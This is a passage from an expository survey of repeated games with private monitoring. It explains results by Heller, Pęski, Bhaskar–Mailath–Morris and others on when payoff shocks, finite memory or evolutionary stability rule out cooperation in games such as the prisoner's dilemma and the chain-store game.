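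For a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, they prove that if private signals are conditionally independent and have full support, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is the one-round equilibrium in every round. They consider the first round in which someone randomizes or responds to a signal. Before that round, everyone's actions are predictable, so the players' private histories are independent, and a player can't learn anything about the others' histories from her own. A player who takes different actions after different histories must therefore be indifferent between them. To be indifferent at a range of discount factors, she must get the same payoff from these actions in the current round alone. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round.

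The result depends on that last step. Cavounidis and colleagues give a counterexample in which two players choose between hawk and dove. If both play dove they get 4 each, and if both play hawk they get nothing. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 1. Signals are wrong 10 per cent of the time. In odd rounds both play dove, which is not a one-round equilibrium. In even rounds, a player whose last signal was hawk plays hawk, and one whose last signal was dove plays hawk with probability 4/9. If both played dove in the odd round, each plays hawk in the next with probability 1/2, which is a one-round equilibrium. A player who deviates to hawk in an odd round faces a hawk in the next with probability 17/18. Patient players therefore don't deviate, and no probability has to change with the discount factor.

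This equilibrium uses one round of memory and meets the Blackwell criterion, but it violates Barton's principle. Both players are certain to play dove in odd rounds, so a hawk signal on the path of play must be an error, and a player who responds to it is only choosing between equally good actions. The two criteria therefore exclude different equilibria. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open which equilibria would meet their Blackwell criterion if payoffs also varied at random.

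Requiring the same strategy to work at every high discount factor is arguably too strict, since players who know how patient they are could choose their probabilities accordingly. Tit-for-tat with correlated signals can also fail this criterion, because it stops working when players are too patient. But in the partnership game with the first set of payoffs, it works over a wide range of discount factors without adjustment, whereas Ely and Välimäki's strategy with fixed probabilities works at only one.

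### Invasion by defectors

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, asks whether a population would keep playing a belief-free equilibrium. Pairs drawn from a large population play the repeated game, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every other best reply to it earns less against itself than the original strategy earns against that reply. This condition is hard to satisfy when players are indifferent, because every strategy is then a best reply.

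In the example, suppose everyone starts in R and a few people begin to defect in every round.

| | Partner uses the two-state strategy | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-state strategy** | 0.980 | −0.389 |
| **Always defect** | 0.980 | 0 |

Defectors earn as much as everyone else against the two-state strategy and more than everyone else against other defectors, so they earn more on average however many of them there are. Their advantage is tiny while they are rare, because they seldom meet each other, but it grows as they spread.

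Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable only if players play a one-round equilibrium in every round. Because evolutionary stability excludes some plausible equilibria, he also proposes a much weaker test, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with cooperation fails the weaker test, as do the versions with review phases and the belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara.

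Strict incentives can make cooperation stable when signals are correlated. Heller notes that some finite-recall equilibria with almost-public signals are evolutionarily stable, as is a strict example of Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibria. Communication can also make cooperation stable in the weaker sense. When Heller wrote, nobody had found a stable way to cooperate with independent signals and no communication, and he left open whether one exists. Sugaya and Takahashi prove that generically only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring. Heller suggests that their theorem and his result together leave defection as the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands both kinds of disturbance.

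In an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, which Heller cites, subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals and retaliated more severely when the signals were more accurate. Ely and Välimäki's strategy implies the reverse, because a milder response is enough to deter defection when signals are more reliable. In the example, the probability of punishing a bad signal falls from 0.214 when signals are wrong 20 per cent of the time to 0.105 when they are wrong 5 per cent of the time.

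## Many signals and payoff shocks: when finite memory rules out cooperation

Small private shocks to payoffs undermine one-round belief-free strategies, but they need not harm strict strategies such as tit-for-tat with almost-public signals. In *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, Pęski (2012) gives conditions under which neither kind can sustain cooperation. Players can receive infinitely many different private signals, and the beliefs these signals give them about the other players vary without gaps. Each player's strategy sorts the past into finitely many classes, and payoffs vary slightly at random. The players then play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every round.

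### Drawing a line between good and bad

Suppose player 1's signal is a number $x$ between 0 and 1 instead of good or bad, scaled so that $x$ is the probability she then assigns to player 2 cooperating next. As in the first tit-for-tat example, cooperating instead of defecting gains her 0.200 if he cooperates and loses her 0.075 if he defects. Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore $0.275x-0.075$, which is positive when $x$ is above 0.273.

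If her payoffs never varied, she could call readings above 0.273 "good" and the others "bad", and remember only which of the two she saw. Suppose instead that cooperating also brings her a small extra payoff, which changes every round and is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Only she sees it, just before she chooses. For a reading $x$ between 0.091 and 0.455, she then cooperates with probability $2.75x-0.25$.

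| Reading | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of cooperating** | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1 |

A player who remembers only whether a reading was "good" or "bad" must choose the same probability after 0.28 as after 0.40, so her choice is wrong after at least one of them. She must also treat 0.27 and 0.28 differently, although her best choice is almost the same after both. Dividing the readings into three hundred classes would make these mistakes smaller but wouldn't remove them. With finitely many classes, she can choose optimally after every reading only if her best choice doesn't depend on the reading.

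### Connected monitoring

The example depends on there being no gap in the beliefs that the readings can produce. Pęski calls this property connected monitoring. Let $b(a,y;\sigma)$ be a player's belief about what the others have just done and seen, after she took action $a$ and saw signal $y$, when the others choose their actions according to $\sigma$. Two pairs of actions and signals are $\gamma$-close if

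$$\sup_{\sigma}\,\big\|\,b(a,y;\sigma)-b(a',y';\sigma)\,\big\|\le\gamma .$$

Monitoring is connected if it has full support and meets two conditions for every $\gamma > 0$. First, whenever we divide the signals that can follow an action into two groups, some signal in one group is $\gamma$-close to some signal in the other. Second, for any two of a player's actions, some signal that can follow one is $\gamma$-close to some signal that can follow the other.

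Informative monitoring with finitely many signals can't be connected, because there is a smallest gap between finitely many different beliefs. Pęski's signals form an infinite list rather than a continuum, but they can still be arbitrarily close together, like the fractions between 0 and 1.

Public monitoring is as far from connected as possible. A player who sees one report is certain that everyone else saw it too, so any two reports lead to completely different beliefs about what the others saw. Conditionally independent signals usually fail to be connected because they violate the condition on actions. In the earlier example with independent misreadings, player 1's belief that her partner had seen a good signal was 0.95 after she cooperated and 0.05 after she defected, and no signal she received could narrow that gap.

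### Finite past and finite recall

A strategy has a finite past if, at each date, it has only finitely many different plans for the rest of the game. It has a $K$-bounded past if it has at most $K$ such plans at each date. An automaton with $K$ states therefore has a $K$-bounded past, however long it remembers a signal.

Finite recall limits how far back a strategy looks, while a finite past limits how finely it distinguishes between histories, and a strategy can have either property without the other.

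| Strategy | Finite recall | Finite past | Bounded past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying strategy, good or bad signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger, good or bad signals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief-threshold strategy, good or bad signals | No | Yes | No |
| Cooperate with a probability equal to the last reading | Yes | No | No |

Every strategy has a finite past when there are finitely many signals, because only finitely many histories are possible by any given date. The assumption therefore restricts players only when there are infinitely many signals. Pęski argues that the restriction is mild, since a strategy without a finite past may require a player to tell infinitely many histories apart.

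As in most of the cases above, the limit applies only to the equilibrium strategies, not to deviations. Pęski shows that the main theorem would still hold if deviations also had to have a finite past, because players could still approximate any deviation closely enough. It is unknown whether the theorem would hold if deviations had to have a $K$-bounded past.

### Why the past has no effect

Two rounds are enough to show how the proof works. In round two, player 1 chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. Let $D(h)$ be her expected gain from choosing $a$ instead of $b$ after the history $h$, leaving out the shocks, and let $e$ be the difference that the shocks make. She chooses $a$ if $D(h)+e$ is positive, so

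$$\Pr(a\mid h)=\Pr\big(e>-D(h)\big).$$

Her gain $D(h)$ depends on the history only through her beliefs about what the others have seen. Because monitoring is connected, these beliefs form a connected set. So however we divide her histories into two groups, we can find a history in each group such that her beliefs after the two histories are as close as we like.

The shocks then make her behavior continuous in her beliefs. If two histories lead to nearly the same beliefs, $D$ is nearly the same after both. Since $e$ has a probability density, a small change in $D$ can change the probability of $a$ only slightly. Without the shocks, this probability could jump from 0 to 1 at the belief where she is indifferent.

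A finite-recall strategy divides histories into finitely many classes and plays $a$ with the same probability throughout each class. Two classes are linked if a history in one and a history in the other can have arbitrarily close beliefs. By continuity, linked classes must have the same probability of $a$, because any fixed difference would be too large once beliefs are close enough.

The links must connect all the classes. Otherwise we could split the classes into two groups with a gap between their beliefs, which connected monitoring rules out. The probability of $a$ is therefore the same after every history. This step requires finitely many classes, because infinitely many tiny changes could add up to a large one, as they do in the table of readings.

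In a longer game, the beliefs must also stay connected in later rounds. Suppose two nearby signals put a player in different groups of histories, and she then observes the same things after either signal. Some later observations could make the two beliefs diverge, much as a run of good signals magnified small doubts under grim trigger. But Pęski shows that at least one sequence of later observations keeps them close, which is enough for the argument.

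Once the past has no effect on anyone's behavior, nobody can be rewarded or punished later for what they do now, so each player takes the action that is best in the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma with small shocks, players always defect, whatever the discount factor. Players can still benefit from plans that depend only on the date. For example, two firms can take turns being the larger producer, because they play an equilibrium of the one-round game each time.

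The theorem applies to all Nash equilibria, so it covers sequential equilibria as well.

### Large but finite numbers of signals

Pęski measures how far monitoring is from connected with a number $C$, which is 0 for connected monitoring and 1 for public monitoring. If there are many signals, $C$ can be very small without being zero. In an equilibrium with a $K$-bounded past, each player's behavior at a given date then differs from a single rule that ignores the past by less than

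$$\frac{K\,C}{\kappa},\qquad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{1-\beta}{100\,M\,L\,|A|^{2}},$$

provided that $C$ is below $\kappa$. Here $M$ is a bound on payoffs, $L$ is larger the more tightly the shocks are concentrated, and $|A|$ is the number of action combinations. The players also come close to playing a one-round equilibrium.

The bound gets tighter as $C$ falls, so more signals can mean fewer possible outcomes if the number of classes stays the same. Pęski contrasts this with most work on imperfect monitoring, in which more signals usually allow more outcomes.

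The guarantee is very weak in practice. With two players, two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $L=1$, the value of $\kappa$ is 1/16,000. For strategies with two states, the theorem then guarantees behavior within 0.1 of a rule that ignores the past only if $C$ is below about 3 in a million. In the partnership game, $C$ is above 0.9. The guarantee weakens further as players become more patient, because $\kappa$ goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Unless monitoring is exactly connected, the theorem therefore implies nothing about sufficiently patient players, the usual subject of folk theorems.

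### How common is connected monitoring?

Pęski proves that connected monitoring is generic when each player has infinitely many possible signals. The proof uses extreme richness, a property that implies connectedness. Monitoring is extremely rich if, after each action, its signals can produce approximately any belief that a signal could produce under any other full-support monitoring. Extremely rich monitoring exists arbitrarily close to any other monitoring.

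Monitoring can be extremely rich even if players receive ordinary good or bad signals 999 times in 1,000 and signals from an extremely rich set the rest of the time. However rare the unusual signals are, the theorem rules out every finite-past equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma except permanent defection, as long as the shocks are small.

The theorem excludes the copying strategy because it isn't exactly optimal, but a player can lose very little by using it. Suppose we add the unusual signals and payoff shocks of at most 0.01 to the first tit-for-tat example, and both players use the copying strategy and treat every unusual signal as bad. They respond correctly after ordinary signals. After an unusual signal, the wrong choice lowers a player's payoff by at most about 0.2, but such signals occur only once in 1,000 rounds. She could therefore gain no more than about 0.0002 per round by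 sorting the signals perfectly.

Pęski's notion of closeness is also weaker than the one in Mailath and Morris's definition of almost-public monitoring. Pęski requires only that the overall probabilities be close, so a player may learn nothing about the others from some rare signals, or even infer from them that the others probably misread the public signal. With finitely many signals, sufficiently accurate almost-public monitoring is never connected, so Pęski's theorem doesn't conflict with the finite-recall folk theorem of Mailath and Olszewski.

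### Without each assumption

If players see only good or bad signals, the copying strategy survives small payoff shocks, because there is a gap between the beliefs that follow good signals and those that follow bad ones, and the cutoff for cooperating can lie inside it. In the first tit-for-tat example, cooperating after a bad signal would lower a player's payoff by at least 0.019, whatever she believes at that point, so smaller shocks never change her choice.

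Pęski constructs another equilibrium for almost all finite monitoring structures with enough signals, when at least two players have five or more actions. He chooses the payoffs to suit the signals. In odd rounds, everyone plays a fixed, strict one-round equilibrium. In even rounds, two of the players base their actions on their last signals. Because these signals are correlated, each player's signal helps her predict the other's action and gives her a strict incentive to act on that prediction, even with small payoff shocks.

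The same construction shows why the assumption of finite memory matters. If monitoring is connected but very close to finite monitoring, the players can follow the original plan after ordinary signals and choose best replies after the rare ones. This gives an equilibrium in which the past affects behavior, but some player's strategy must distinguish infinitely many classes of histories.

Without payoff shocks, Ely and Välimäki's belief-free strategies can approximate full cooperation when monitoring is almost perfect. Almost-perfect monitoring can be connected. Sugaya's folk theorem for finitely many signals also relies heavily on belief-free methods, and Pęski considers it unclear whether that theorem would still hold with payoff shocks.

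If signals are public, players can divide infinitely many possible signals into "high" and "low" and be certain that everyone classifies them the same way. A folk theorem with finite-past strategies then holds, provided the signals distinguish well enough between different deviations.

Pęski's theorem doesn't cover conditionally independent signals, but they don't make cooperation easy. Barton considers players who see a public signal and conditionally independent private signals, and whose payoffs vary privately. If their choices don't depend on this variation in payoffs, every equilibrium is a perfect public equilibrium, even with unlimited memory. The private signals are useless because players can't learn anything from them about what the others will do.

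Players can make private signals informative by letting their payoff shocks affect their choices. In a public goods game, for example, those who need cash most might contribute nothing, so a bad signal would be evidence that someone held back. Barton argues informally that when signals are noisier, more people must hold back, or players would dismiss bad signals as errors. Milder punishments make more people willing to hold back. This would explain why the subjects in the experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama retaliated less when signals were less accurate.

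Pęski's result also depends on when the shock arrives. In the main model, a player sorts the past into classes before she learns her next shock. If she instead learns the shock together with her last signal, she can combine the two at once. In the example with readings, she then needs only two classes, because she has to remember only whether to cooperate. Pęski proves that, with extremely rich monitoring, players in every finite-past equilibrium under this timing use only the last round's action and signal along with the shock. This permits one-round memory but doesn't guarantee that any such equilibrium involves cooperation.

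### Players who move in turn

When only one player moves at a time, payoff shocks and finite memory can make the past irrelevant even without infinitely many signals. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, illustrate this with a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in every round. Each competitor sees only what happened in the previous round. If he stays out, he and the store each get 1. If he enters, the store can accommodate him, which gives him 2 and the store 0, or fight, which gives him 0 and the store $-c$.

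Without shocks, the store can deter entry by fighting half the time, whatever has happened before. Entrants are then indifferent between entering and staying out, so they can stay out unless the store accommodated someone in the last round. If it did, they enter with probability $c/[\beta(1+c)]$ (0.556 for $c=1$ and $\beta=0.9$). This probability makes the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and nobody enters on the path of play.

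Payoff shocks break this arrangement. The next entrant will see only the current round, so earlier rounds can't affect which responses to an entrant are best for the store today. The shocks almost always leave the store with a single best response, so its behavior doesn't depend on earlier rounds. Today's entrant therefore has no reason to respond to the last round. Fighting then deters nobody, and if the shocks are small, every entrant comes in and the store accommodates them.

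A Markov strategy depends only on the current state (the facts that still matter for payoffs) and possibly on the date. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that only Markov equilibria survive small independent payoff shocks if players move one at a time and at most one of them can see arbitrarily far into the past. The proof works backwards from the last player who could respond to an old event. Nobody after her will respond to it, so she has no reason to respond either. The same reasoning then applies to the player before her.

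An earlier version, *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012), states the argument in terms of recall. If one player's best reply uses events from more than $K$ rounds ago, some other player's strategy must use events from more than $K+1$ rounds ago. The required memory keeps growing, so either play is Markov or at least two players have unlimited recall. In the chain-store game, an equilibrium close to the one that deters entry survives the shocks if both sides can remember how many times in a row the store has just accommodated entry.

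Markov equilibria may still involve cooperation when players take turns, because the other player's last action remains in force and is part of the state. The 2012 version includes a prisoner's dilemma with two ways to cooperate, in which copying each other's current action is an equilibrium for discount factors between 0.5 and about 0.645. When players move simultaneously, no past action remains in force, and the only Markov equilibria are sequences of one-round equilibria.

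Less precise information can also restore cooperation. In another example from Bhaskar and colleagues, each player in a sequence decides whether to pay 1, which gives the previous player 2. She sees only how many of the last two players paid. In equilibrium she pays if both did and refuses otherwise. If exactly one paid, her immediate predecessor most likely refused, since any other explanation requires two mistakes. Her own payment would then not lead the next player to pay, so she strictly prefers to refuse. The signal lets an old action influence play for longer than any player could observe it separately.

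Pęski obtained a similar result for private signals in an unpublished 2009 paper, summarized in the later article. If players move asynchronously, strategies have a finite past, and the possible beliefs form an open, connected set, then a player's set of best replies in each round can't depend on older information, except perhaps on what she learned in the first round. With independent payoff shocks, every equilibrium is Markov.

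These arguments don't extend to players who move simultaneously and see each other's actions. Each may have a strict incentive to respond to the last round because the other is also responding to it. In a simultaneous version of the chain-store game, suppose the entrant stays out and the store is ready to fight if both did so in the previous round, and otherwise the entrant comes in and the store accommodates. If the store is patient enough, these strategies, which recall only one round, form a strict equilibrium that survives small payoff shocks. Bhaskar and colleagues leave open whether belief-free equilibria could also survive such shocks if players used strategies with longer but finite recall.
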